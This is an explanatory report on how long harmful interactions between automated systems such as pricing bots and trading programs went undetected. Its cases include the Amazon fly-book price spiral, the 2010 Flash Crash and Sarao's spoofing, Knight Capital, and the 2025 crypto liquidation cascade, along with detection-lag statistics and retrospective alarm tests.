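# How long harmful interactions between automated systems went undetected, and what finally exposed them

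## How to measure the time a harm stays hidden

Since the 2000s, companies have handed more and more routine decisions to software. Programs trade shares, set prices in online shops and at petrol stations, bid for advertising space, choose which posts a reader sees and, lately, carry out whole tasks as AI agents. These programs usually interact with others. A pricing program reads a rival's price and sets its own in response, and the rival's program then responds to that. Such exchanges can do harm that no owner planned, and because every program involved is working as its owner intended, the harm can run for a long time before anybody recognises it. Working out how long it ran and what exposed it depends on dates, some of which are much harder to establish than others.

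### What counts as an interaction harm

An interaction harm is harm that two or more automated systems produce by responding to one another, and that none of them would produce alone. Research on AI agents uses much the same idea. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as one in which each agent's behaviour can depend on the others, and which can behave in ways that "no single agent's design fully predicts". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes feedback loops that arise when systems adapt to each other in its list of dangers, and treats liability for harm that no single system caused as an open question.

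This idea predates AI agents. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul warned that large software systems would increasingly behave in unwanted ways that were hard to predict from their components. The accident researcher Nancy Leveson told *Control*, a trade magazine for automation engineers, that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed".

One way to apply the definition is to imagine one system's output held constant and ask whether the other would still do the damage. If it would, the fault is in one program. For example, a seller's software that drops a decimal point will misprice a book whatever the competition does. Fraud is different. When people agree to fix prices and let software carry out the agreement, their programs may well react to each other, but the harm comes from the agreement, which the people who made it knew about from the first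 day. Reid and colleagues similarly exclude failures in which a human breaks the agreed rules.

Harmful interactions are hard to separate from ordinary faults and from fraud. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes cascading failures among multi-agent risks, in which one agent's error spreads through others and grows. A cascade begins with an ordinary fault, so one has to ask how much of the damage would have remained if the other systems had not reacted. Fraud is hard to separate because rivals who use the same pricing software may never speak to each other, and a court then has to decide whether they agreed to anything.

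### The dates to fix

Onset is the date the harmful interaction began. First notice is when someone first saw a symptom, whether or not they understood it. Diagnosis is when someone identified the interaction as the cause, and disclosure is when the harm and its cause became public. The harm itself can end at any point in this sequence. The 2010 Flash Crash, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within one afternoon, ended long before anyone could explain it.

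The detection lag is the time from onset to diagnosis. The times from onset to first notice and from onset to disclosure need separate figures because they point to different failings. Years without any notice mean that nobody was looking in the right place, while years between notice and diagnosis mean that people looked but did not understand what they saw. In *The Complexity of Failure*, Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr describe one reason for such misunderstanding, which is that people habitually blame a system's failure on a broken component. Investigators of a Trans World Airlines crash off New York said they were searching for the "eureka part". An interaction harm has no such part, so the search for one can continue until the investigators give up.

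The first person to notice a harm may be an operator, who runs one of the systems, or an affected party, who loses from the harm. It may also be an overseer, such as a regulator or the company that owns the marketplace, or an outsider with no stake. They see different data. An operator knows its own program's decisions but usually sees only the public side of a rival's, while the marketplace's owner may hold the records of both.

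The onset date is usually the least reliable. In the German fuel market, economists had to infer from stations' pricing behaviour when the stations had adopted pricing software. Researchers who study cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices, have long had the same problem. According to Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, a cartel's official start date is either the earliest date for which evidence survives or a date negotiated between the defendants and the authority. In both cases the cartel probably began earlier, which makes the recorded duration too short.

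### The price of a book about flies

One small case from 2011 is simple enough that nearly all of it can be reconstructed. A postdoctoral researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 work on developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the other's price as $2,198,177.95. Eisen at first suspected a joke, but both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, looked legitimate and had thousands of customer ratings. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening the more expensive one cost $3,536,675.57.

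Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the two rules. Once a day, profnath's software set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to make it the cheapest new copy. Some hours later, bordeebook's software set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged 27% more because it did not own the book. It could list a copy on the strength of its good ratings, buy profnath's if an order came in, and cover the purchase with the markup. Each rule makes commercial sense if the other seller's price is fixed. If profnath's price did not change, bordeebook's would rise once, to 27% above it, and stay there.

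Under these two rules, the prices never settle. If bordeebook's price is *p*, profnath moves to 0.9983*p* and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, or about 1.2684*p*. After *n* rounds, bordeebook's price is about *p* × 1.2684^*n*. As Eisen pointed out, any two sellers whose factors multiply to more than 1 will produce this kind of spiral.

The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, which is 10.781 times the $2,198,177.95 that bordeebook was asking at the first look. The number of rounds between the two figures is

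ln(10.781) / ln(1.2684) = 2.3778 / 0.23778 = 10.0

That is ten rounds with nothing left over, so both rules must have held unbroken for as long as Eisen was watching. At one round a day the first look fell on about 8 April. (Eisen has bordeebook's price rising twice by the end of the second day, which would also allow 9 April.)

Nobody recorded the earlier prices, but on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If profnath had also started at about $106, its price would have taken about 41 rounds to reach $1,730,045.91. Counting back to $106 from bordeebook's higher price gives 42. At one round a day, the spiral would have begun in the last days of February, about six weeks before the postdoc saw the prices.

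Late February is a best guess, and it depends more on the pace of the rounds than on the assumed starting price. Because the growth is exponential, doubling the starting price to $212 shortens the history by only three rounds. Two rounds a day would halve the six weeks, and a fortnight's pause in either seller's software would add a fortnight. The rules may also have changed along the way, and events after the reset give some reason to worry about that. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* recorded the book at $237.19 on 23 April, when four rounds from the reset would have taken bordeebook's price to $349. Three days later AskWoody, a computing newsletter, found one new copy left, bordeebook's, at $976.98. No whole number of rounds from the reset prices gives either figure. The old pattern had broken down within a week, and it may also have been interrupted before April without anyone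 noticing.

The other dates are firmer. An affected party, a would-be buyer, first noticed the prices on about 8 April. On the second day, Eisen saw that at least one seller was pricing in response to the other, and soon afterwards worked out the full mechanism. An operator, evidently profnath, stopped the spiral on 19 April. Eisen had disclosed the episode in a post by 22 April, when his brother Jonathan Eisen linked to it on his own blog. The detection lag was therefore a little over six weeks, and nearly all of it passed before anybody looked at the two prices, which Amazon displayed the whole time.

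### The retrospective monitor test

A retrospective monitor test uses a price history to check whether a specified signal, computed from data that existed at the time, would have raised an alarm early enough for someone to act, and how many false alarms it would have raised. A crude signal for the fly book is that a new copy costs more than ten times as much as the cheapest used one. With used copies at $35.54, the threshold is $355.40. The table estimates bordeebook's earlier prices by working backwards from the first observed price, and includes two looser versions of the same alarm.

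| Rounds from first look | Approximate date in 2011 | bordeebook's price | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| −42 to −41 | 25–26 February | $100–130 | Estimated onset |
| −36 | 3 March | $421 | Passes 10 times the used price |
| −27 | 12 March | $3,580 | Passes 100 times the used price |
| −17 | 22 March | $38,600 | Passes 1,000 times the used price |
| 0 | 8 April | $2,198,177.95 | First notice |
| +10 | 18 April | $23,698,655.93 | Peak |

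The crude alarm would have gone off five weeks before anyone looked, leaving ample time to contact the two booksellers. This result does not depend on the guessed starting price, because the count runs back from a price that people saw. It assumes that used copies cost about the same in March as in April, and that there was one round of price changes a day.

Hindsight is the main danger in a test of this kind, because anyone who knows the story can design a signal to fit it. An alarm for two prices in the ratio 1.270589 would catch this spiral almost at once and would probably never catch another. A useful signal is one that a sensible person might have chosen beforehand, and its success should not depend on one particular number. This signal works across a range of thresholds. Each tenfold loosening delays detection by fewer than ten days (ln 10 / 0.23778 = 9.7 rounds), and even the loosest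 version detects the spiral more than two weeks before the postdoc did.

False alarms are harder to judge, because that requires running the same alarm over listings where nothing was wrong, and only Amazon could have done that for March 2011. An out-of-print monograph might reasonably cost ten times as much new as used, so the strictest version of the alarm could have flagged many harmless listings. Legitimate new prices at a thousand times the used price must be very rare. If we had to choose a single threshold, it would be that one, although it loses 19 of the 36 days of warning.

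Applying the test also requires naming someone who would have received the alarm and could have acted on it, such as Amazon or the sellers. For the sellers, a simple price ceiling would have been enough. Eisen remarked that neither program had a built-in sanity check.

Hindsight also affects the choice of case, though less obviously. People noticed the fly book because its price was absurd. Two programs that pushed each other's prices 10% too high and then settled there would have set off none of these alarms and drawn no attention, and they might still be running.

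### Why known cases understate the lag

The harms that nobody has found yet are missing from every average, and they are disproportionately the slow ones. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a hidden harm faces the same chance of discovery at every moment, at a rate of 15% a year. The wait then follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/0.15, or 6.7 years. Now take a batch of such harms that all began five years ago. The share discovered so far is

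1 − e^(−0.15 × 5) = 0.53

and the mean lag among that 53% is

1/0.15 − 5 × e^(−0.75) / (1 − e^(−0.75)) = 2.2 years

or a third of the true figure. Every date in the file may be perfectly correct. Time cures the problem, but slowly: after twenty years 95% of the batch is known and the mean lag has crept up to 5.6 years. If the harms began at a steady pace over the five years, instead of all at the start, matters are worse, with 30% known and a mean lag of 1.5 years.

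Epidemiologists call this right truncation. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an estimate of the incubation period of COVID-19 in early 2020 that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 when corrected for truncation. The correction lengthened the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. They add that in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the uncorrected mean can be up to 50% too low. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that this happens because a larger share of infections is recent during rapid growth, and a recent case enters the data only if its outcome came quickly. Data on incidents among AI agents could be distorted in the same way, because organisations are deploying such agents rapidly, according to Reid and colleagues.

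The 15% figure comes from research on human price-fixing cartels, which are also hidden and can also be dated once an authority uncovers them. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that the chance of US federal authorities indicting a given conspiracy in a given year was "at most between 0.13 and 0.17". Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so they worked from the durations of discovered ones. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, explain the model. Cartels form at random at a constant rate θ and end at a constant rate λ. Their durations then follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, and the number active at any moment averages θ/λ. If the process has run long enough to reach a steady state, the best estimate of λ is one divided by the average duration. Shorter durations in the record therefore imply quicker discovery.

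For 70 Spanish cartels that lasted 9.4 years on average, this method gives a detection rate of 10.7% a year. It had earlier given about 13% for the European Union. The newest and highest of these estimates is 25% for Peru, with a range from 18% to 31%, which Galano and García Oré (2026) calculated in *Probability of Cartel Detection* from 44 cartels that lasted 3.5 years on average. They warn against reading this as a sign of better policing, because the method gives a high detection rate whenever cartels are short-lived, whatever the cause.

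The main weakness of this approach is that a cartel can end either because an authority catches it or because its members fall out, and Harrington and Wei showed that durations show only the combined rate. If a cartel collapses in a given year with probability *k* and an authority discovers it with probability *q*, the data give only the survival rate (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*), so the two probabilities cannot be separated. An annual death rate of 15% would result if every cartel ended in discovery. It would also result if the yearly chance of discovery were 5% and the yearly chance of collapse about 10.5%, in which case two thirds of all cartels would never come to light. The often-quoted 15% is therefore a ceiling on the rate of discovery. Harrington and Wei, who estimate the death rate at 17%, add that many economists, including one of the pair, had misread the 15% figure.

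Finland's legal cartels give some idea of how far the true detection rate might be below the ceiling. Cartels were legal there until the early 1990s, and more than 900 registered voluntarily. According to the American Economic Association's summary of a study of that register, an existing cartel had an 80–90% chance of surviving to the next year. So 10–20% of these cartels ended each year even though they had no reason to fear discovery, which is about the rate that researchers elsewhere had attributed to detection. The comparison is rough, since legal and secret cartels may break up for different reasons, but it makes it unlikely that discovery accounts for most of the 15%.

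Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg*, used another method, from ecology. Biologists mark the animals they trap, release them, and infer the chance of capture from how many they trap again. Ormosi treated firms that the European Commission had caught more than once as recaptured animals, and concluded that less than a fifth of cartels are discovered. This method doesn't rely on durations, but it too gives an upper bound on the share discovered, because firms that are never caught are presumably harder to catch.

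Harrington and Wei also show that the truncation argument does not always hold. If all cartels face the same odds of discovery and have been forming at a constant rate for a very long time, the discovered ones last exactly as long, on average, as the rest. The sample is representative because discovery removes the same fraction of young and old cartels each year. Known cases understate the lag only if the harms are recent or the odds of discovery vary.

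Both conditions are likely to hold for interaction harms. Much of the software is new, and a textbook priced at $23 million is easier to notice than a small rise in the price of petrol. Suppose half of all harms have a discovery rate of 50% a year and the other half a rate of 5%. The true mean lag is 11 years. Five years after onset, the harms discovered so far have a mean lag of only 1.7 years, and four out of five of them are from the group with the higher discovery rate. The distortion is much smaller in a long-established population. In Harrington and Wei's simulations it is mostly under 20%, and it can go in either direction because unstable cartels that collapse early also tend to be missing from the record.

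The assumption that the detection rate is constant also needs checking. Galano and García Oré tested it on the Peruvian cartels by fitting a more flexible curve, in which a shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate and a value below 1 means that cartels become harder to catch as they age. They obtained 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.03, which is only just compatible with a constant rate. If old harms are harder to find, perhaps because people have come to see the prices as normal, the average wait is longer than a constant-rate formula fitted to the early discoveries would suggest.

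A detection rate for cartels also does not carry over directly to software. Cartel members know what they are doing and any of them can confess, and many authorities offer leniency to the first who does. Two booksellers whose programs keep raising prices in response to each other cannot confess, because they do not know it is happening. But they are not hiding anything, and their prices may be visible to anyone who reloads the page.

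## Official investigations of market crashes

The fly book's price climbed for weeks before anybody looked at it. Thousands of people are watching during a stock-market crash, so they notice it within minutes, and nearly all of the detection lag is the time investigators take to work out the cause. That time depends largely on which records they ask for. The official inquiry into the US Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 took five months and overlooked one trader's orders. The public didn't hear of him until nearly five years after the crash.

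### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash of May 6, 2010 began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on an electronic exchange owned by CME Group. Share prices stay close to the E-mini's because trading programs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Fears about Greek government debt had been pushing both down all day. The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. According to the report, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

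Two minutes later, an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took twenty minutes. The firm's only other sale of that size in the previous twelve months, which it had carried out partly by hand and taking price into account, had taken more than five hours.

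The first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. By 2:41 they had built up about 3,300 contracts and began to sell them. There were few other buyers, so these firms passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which the joint report compares to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the whole market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

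For a program that takes its pace from volume, this mattered a great deal. Suppose that ordinary business supplies *B* contracts of trading a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in all as fast traders pass it on. If last minute's volume was *V*, the next minute's is

*V′* = *B* + 0.09 *m* *V*

and volume settles at *B* / (1 − 0.09*m*). If each contract changes hands once, volume ends up 10% above normal. If each changes hands eight times, volume rises to 3.6 times normal, and the program sells 3.6 times as fast. Above about eleven times it never settles. This is a sketch that leaves out prices and holds *m* fixed, but it shows how the 9% rule resembles the two booksellers' rules: it is sensible only if the number it depends on does not depend on it in turn.

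Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-mini lost more than 5%. By then there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The last drop came at 2:45:28. CME's chairman told the Senate that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010). An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to rise.

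Shares took longer to recover. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices looked wrong, and orders to sell were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. The joint report counts more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down 1,010.14 points on the day, or about 9%, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). By 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices.

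Everyone involved could say that their own part had worked. In a reply to the joint report, CME Group (2010) wrote that its controls had "operated as designed" and described the 75,000-contract sale as bona fide hedging. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the fast traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The sale was also small, at 1.3% of the day's volume in that contract, which CME Group put at 5.7 million in a letter to regulators. An earlier sale of the same size had caused no crash, and fast traders trade contracts with one another every day. On the joint report's account, the damage came from the combination of the sale and the fast trading in a market already short of buyers, which makes it an interaction harm.

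### What the investigators missed

The regulators found the big seller quickly. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, singled out a firm that had only sold between 2:32 and 2:51, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported at the time. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, an official list of the inquiry's documents, dates the final report 30 September, and CFTC (2010) announced it a day later. If the final report counts as the diagnosis, the detection lag was 147 days, and disclosure followed one day later.

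Some people disputed the diagnosis from the start. Nanex, a small Illinois company that sells market data, had published an analysis in June 2010. It found that share quotes from the New York Stock Exchange had been reaching the public feed late with time stamps that made them look current, so other firms' programs were responding to old prices. It also found bursts of thousands of quotes a second in single shares, and suspected that traders were sending them to slow down rivals. In October, using the seller's trade records, Nanex argued that the program had mostly offered contracts and waited for buyers, and that most of its sales came after the market had turned. The joint report's figures fit the second point, since they show that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and made more than half of its sales during the recovery.

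On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis on his own account from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about the market. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply displays large sell orders, waits for others to lower their prices in response, buys, and withdraws the sell orders. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, notes that the trick is older than electronic trading, but Sarao used software for it. According to an FBI affidavit that Bloomberg described the week of the arrest, the software kept about $200 million of sell orders in the market on the day of the crash, between 20% and 29% of all sell orders at the time. It replaced or modified those orders 19,000 times, and none of them traded.

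That is why the report missed him. Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC and a co-author of the joint report, told Bloomberg that the two agencies had studied these futures mainly through completed transactions. Such data do not include orders that never trade. The preliminary inquiry had also concentrated on the ten largest holders on each side of the market, and unfilled orders do not give anyone a position.

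CME, in Chicago, had the missing orders all along. It kept a "complete and comprehensive audit trail of every message, every order and every trade", as Duffy told senators in 2014. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, the exchange contacted Sarao in March 2009 and again on the day of the crash. In between, it told his broker that he might be manipulating the market. In an email to the exchange in March 2010, he described some of his orders as a demonstration for a friend of what "the high-frequency geeks" did all day. Yet CME did not connect him to the crash. Four days afterwards, it reported that it had found no "undue concentration of activity" among algorithmic traders or anyone else.

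An outside whistleblower, whose name the lawyer Shayne Stevenson withheld, studied the 2010 flash crash and gave the CFTC an analysis of the trades. By Stevenson's account, this started the case against Sarao. The Justice Department then hired consultants to audit years of Sarao's trading, because the CFTC did not monitor all of the activity in the markets it oversaw. Sarao was publicly exposed two weeks short of five years after the crash. The CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, blamed the delay on the complexity of markets. The regulators must have known earlier, since the whistleblower went to them first.

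### How much Sarao contributed

The CFTC claimed only that the imbalance from Sarao's orders "contributed to market conditions" in which the E-mini plunged, and Massad spoke of many factors coming together. The argument is that trading programs treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall, so they lower or withdraw their own bids. This would have mattered that afternoon because the market lacked buy orders.

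Most outside commentators thought Sarao's part was small. IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* compared him to a looter in a blackout, and his $170–200 million of orders to the $4.1 billion sale. Comparing those amounts is a little unfair, because the first is the value of his orders in the market at one moment and the second is a total over twenty minutes. His share of the sell orders on display, a fifth or more, better measures what other programs saw. Eric Hunsader of Nanex told Fortune (2016) that if the crash was a cake, "Sarao was a pinch of salt". Fortune was reporting on researchers who had rebuilt the entire order book millisecond by millisecond, including cancelled orders. They thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it.

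The timing also makes it less likely that Sarao played a large role in the crash. Prosecutors said he switched the software off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. If his fake sell orders were pushing the price down, removing them should have let it rise. He also kept manipulating the market until 2014, according to the FBI, without another crash of this kind. His manipulation alone was therefore not enough to cause the crash, though the same is true of the big seller, who had earlier completed an equally large sale without trouble. Sarao may still have driven away some buyers in the two hours before the fall, but nobody has managed to measure how many. No court had to, because he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016.

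### Whether an index of one-sided trading gave warning

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011) that the E-mini's trading data had contained a warning. They proposed an index called VPIN (volume-synchronised probability of informed trading), which measures how one-sided trading has become. They reasoned that a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day loses money when everyone else wants to trade in the same direction, and will eventually withdraw.

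To calculate it, one divides the day's trading into buckets of equal volume *V*, typically a fiftieth of an average day, so that the index updates faster when the market is busy. If Bτ and Sτ are the volumes of buying and selling in bucket τ, the index over the last *n* buckets, usually fifty, is

VPIN = ( |S₁ − B₁| + |S₂ − B₂| + … + |Sₙ − Bₙ| ) / (*n* *V*)

It runs from 0, when buying and selling balance in every bucket, to 1, when each bucket is entirely one or the other.

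Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so "buying" here means trades that a buyer initiated. Ordinary trade data often do not show which side initiated a trade, so Easley and colleagues inferred it from price changes. For each minute, they divided the price change by its usual size σ and counted a share Φ(ΔP/σ) of the volume as buying and the rest as selling, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Half of the volume counts as buying if the price has not moved, and 16% if it has fallen by one σ.

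According to their figures, VPIN had entered the top 10% of its historical range by 11:55 a.m. on 6 May and the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the big sale began, it was at its highest level on record.

Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), rebuilt VPIN from CME's own files, which show almost exactly which side initiated each trade. They found that the index reached its record after the crash, not before it. When they replaced the inferred buying and selling with the actual figures, the index moved in the opposite direction. They traced its apparent predictive power to the way it infers buying and selling from price changes. A price move of one standard deviation in either direction makes a minute's trading look 68% one-sided, and a move of two makes it look 95% one-sided, regardless of who was trading. The index therefore rises when prices are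 already volatile, and volatility tends to persist for a while. Once they controlled for recent volume and volatility, VPIN added nothing to a forecast.

In a rejoinder the same year, Easley and colleagues held that Andersen and Bondarenko had tested a different index. They argued that informed traders in fast markets often post an order and wait, so the side that sets off a trade is a poor guide to who is informed, and price changes may be a better one. That is a fair defence of using price changes to infer informed trading, but it doesn't settle whether VPIN provides information that a plain measure of volatility does not. Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case on that point.

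The retrospective monitor test also covers false alarms. An alarm that is on whenever the index is in the highest 5% of its own values will by construction be on for 5% of all trading, equivalent to about thirteen days a year. The usual evidence in VPIN's favour is *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility* (2013), by Wu and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who tested it on about a hundred futures contracts and reported a false-alarm rate of 7%. But they counted an alarm as correct if volatility afterwards was merely above average, and they had tried 16,000 ways of calculating the index. At 1:08 p.m., a supervisor would have had 84 minutes' warning that something might be wrong, but no indication of which programs to look at, and such warnings came about once a month. If Andersen and Bondarenko's version is right, even this overstates how useful the warning would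 have been.

The number of waiting buy orders looks like a better signal than VPIN. It had fallen by more than half before the big sale started, and measuring it requires no inference about anyone's motives. The seller's program could have slowed down as buyers thinned out. Only the exchange's order records could show how often the number halves on a harmless day.

### Automatic pauses

CME's Stop Logic safeguard ended the fall without diagnosing its cause. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price drops to a given level. Stop Logic suspends trading for a few seconds when a chain of these orders, each triggering the next, would carry the price outside a set range. It went off eight times in equity contracts during 2010. On most markets, that many false alarms would be tolerable, since each interrupts trading for only a few seconds.

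CME has since added Velocity Logic, which responds to any price that moves too far too fast. According to Databento, a market-data company, it went off several times in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after the announcement of a pause in US tariffs. Prices were reacting to real news, not to a malfunction.

Shares had no comparable protection in 2010. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares within weeks of the crash and began replacing them with price bands in 2013. On 24 August 2015 the bands set off nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in exchange-traded funds, whose prices depend on those of the shares they hold. With some of those shares halted, traders could no longer work out what the funds were worth. A pause of several seconds also cannot stop the price jumps that researchers later found in old trading records, because those jumps were over in less than a second.

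### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single audit trail for US shares and options, so that future investigators would have every order in one place. Before such a trail existed, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), assembling a record across exchanges meant merging files that often had no common key, which was slow and prone to error.

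| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | SEC proposes the audit trail |
| July 2012 | SEC adopts Rule 613, which obliges the exchanges to build it |
| November 2016 | SEC approves the exchanges' plan |
| April 2020 | SEC allows brokers to start reporting in phases |
| September 2021 | The brokers' regulator retires an older audit trail |
| July 2024 | Exchanges report that the system is complete |
| July 2025 | A federal appeals court strikes down the funding model |
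| March 2026 | SEC approves a revised funding model |
| November 2026 | SEC proposes to repeal Rule 613 and run the system itself |

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took fourteen years from proposal to completion, and a little over two years later the SEC proposed starting again with a different owner, mainly because of the cost. In 2016 the SEC expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Most of the overrun comes from the volume of data. The plan allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year, and 154 trillion arrived in 2024. The cost per million records is about $1.60, below the planned $3.80. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* summarises the 2025 court ruling, which centred on whether exchanges could pass their share of the bill on to brokers. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the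 National Market System Plan* (2026) introduced a revised funding model.

Under the SEC's proposal of 20 November 2026, Congress would fund the Consolidated Audit Trail. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC, and that annual operating costs would fall by more than $100 million. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

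Even the completed system would not have caught Sarao, because it covers stocks and options but not futures such as the E-mini, which the CFTC regulates. The reform that followed the crash therefore leaves out the market where the crash began. The system would have helped with the second half of the afternoon, when sell orders in hundreds of stocks were matched with absurdly low bids across a dozen exchanges.

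It has also become harder to tell from the trail whose orders they are. After years of complaints about privacy and hacking, the SEC had investors' names, addresses and birth years removed, and its staff must now look these up through an older system that handles one request at a time. The trail is also limited by the accuracy of firms' clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the new proposal would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, a fifth of the time the E-mini took to fall its last 12.75 points. When programs respond to each other that fast, two brokers' records may not show which program acted first.

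### Knight Capital's unread emails

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest brokers in US shares, traded over 397 million shares and, according to the SEC, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software installation. Its staff had installed new order-routing software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a disused function, which a setting in the new software switched back on. That function sent out orders without checking whether they had already been filled. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million, as City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reported from the SEC's findings.

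Knight's router would have bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered even if every other program in the market had carried on as before, so this was not an interaction harm. The case is still relevant because the warning came early. One of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of staff about an error in the router at about 8 a.m. and had sent 97 messages by the time the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and that staff did not review them before the opening.

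In a retrospective monitor test, the signal passes on timing because it leaves ample time to respond, an hour and a half, but it fails because no recipient was responsible for responding. We also don't know how many similar emails arrived on ordinary mornings. If there were dozens a day, ignoring them was reasonable. A better alarm would have compared the number of orders going out with the number coming in. Knight had a tool that tracked its financial exposure, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop the orders. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists among the missing safeguards any control that would halt a system in response to its own abnormal behaviour.

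The whole market saw the strange trading that morning. Knight had all of its own records and found the faulty server the same day. The emails did not become public until the SEC issued its order in October 2013, over fourteen months later.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices collapsed after the US announced new tariffs on China. Most of the damage occurred in perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a coin's price, never expire, and are bought largely with borrowed money. A trader who puts down $1,000 for a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. To protect itself, the exchange runs a program that closes the position before that point. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a mathematical study of these systems, describes a simple version that sells only as much of the position as necessary. These sales push the falling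 price down further, which leads the program to close other traders' positions too.

If a sale comes too late or at too bad a price, the account ends at or below zero and leaves the exchange with a bad debt. When the exchange's reserves cannot cover such losses, a second program, called auto-deleveraging, forcibly closes the positions of traders on the winning side. Those traders have done nothing wrong, and may have held the position as insurance against a loss elsewhere.

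The strength of the chain reaction depends on one number, the average count *r* of further liquidations that each liquidation directly sets off. One initial liquidation then leads to

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

in total, provided that *r* is below 1. At 0.5 the cascade doubles the initial shock and at 0.8 it multiplies it by five, while at 1 or more it runs until nothing is left to liquidate. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) estimated this from a log of individual trades and found the October cascade to be below the critical value. The liquidation programs therefore amplified the tariff news but would not have produced a collapse of that size from an ordinary dip.

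Much of the evidence is public, unlike in 2010, but it is incomplete. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of forced closures (liquidations) within a day. It warned that the true total was probably much higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one liquidation a second. Binance once offered fuller files, but *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that the exchange no longer supplies its liquidation records for any date, so the study had to infer forced selling from the number of open contracts and the direction of trades.

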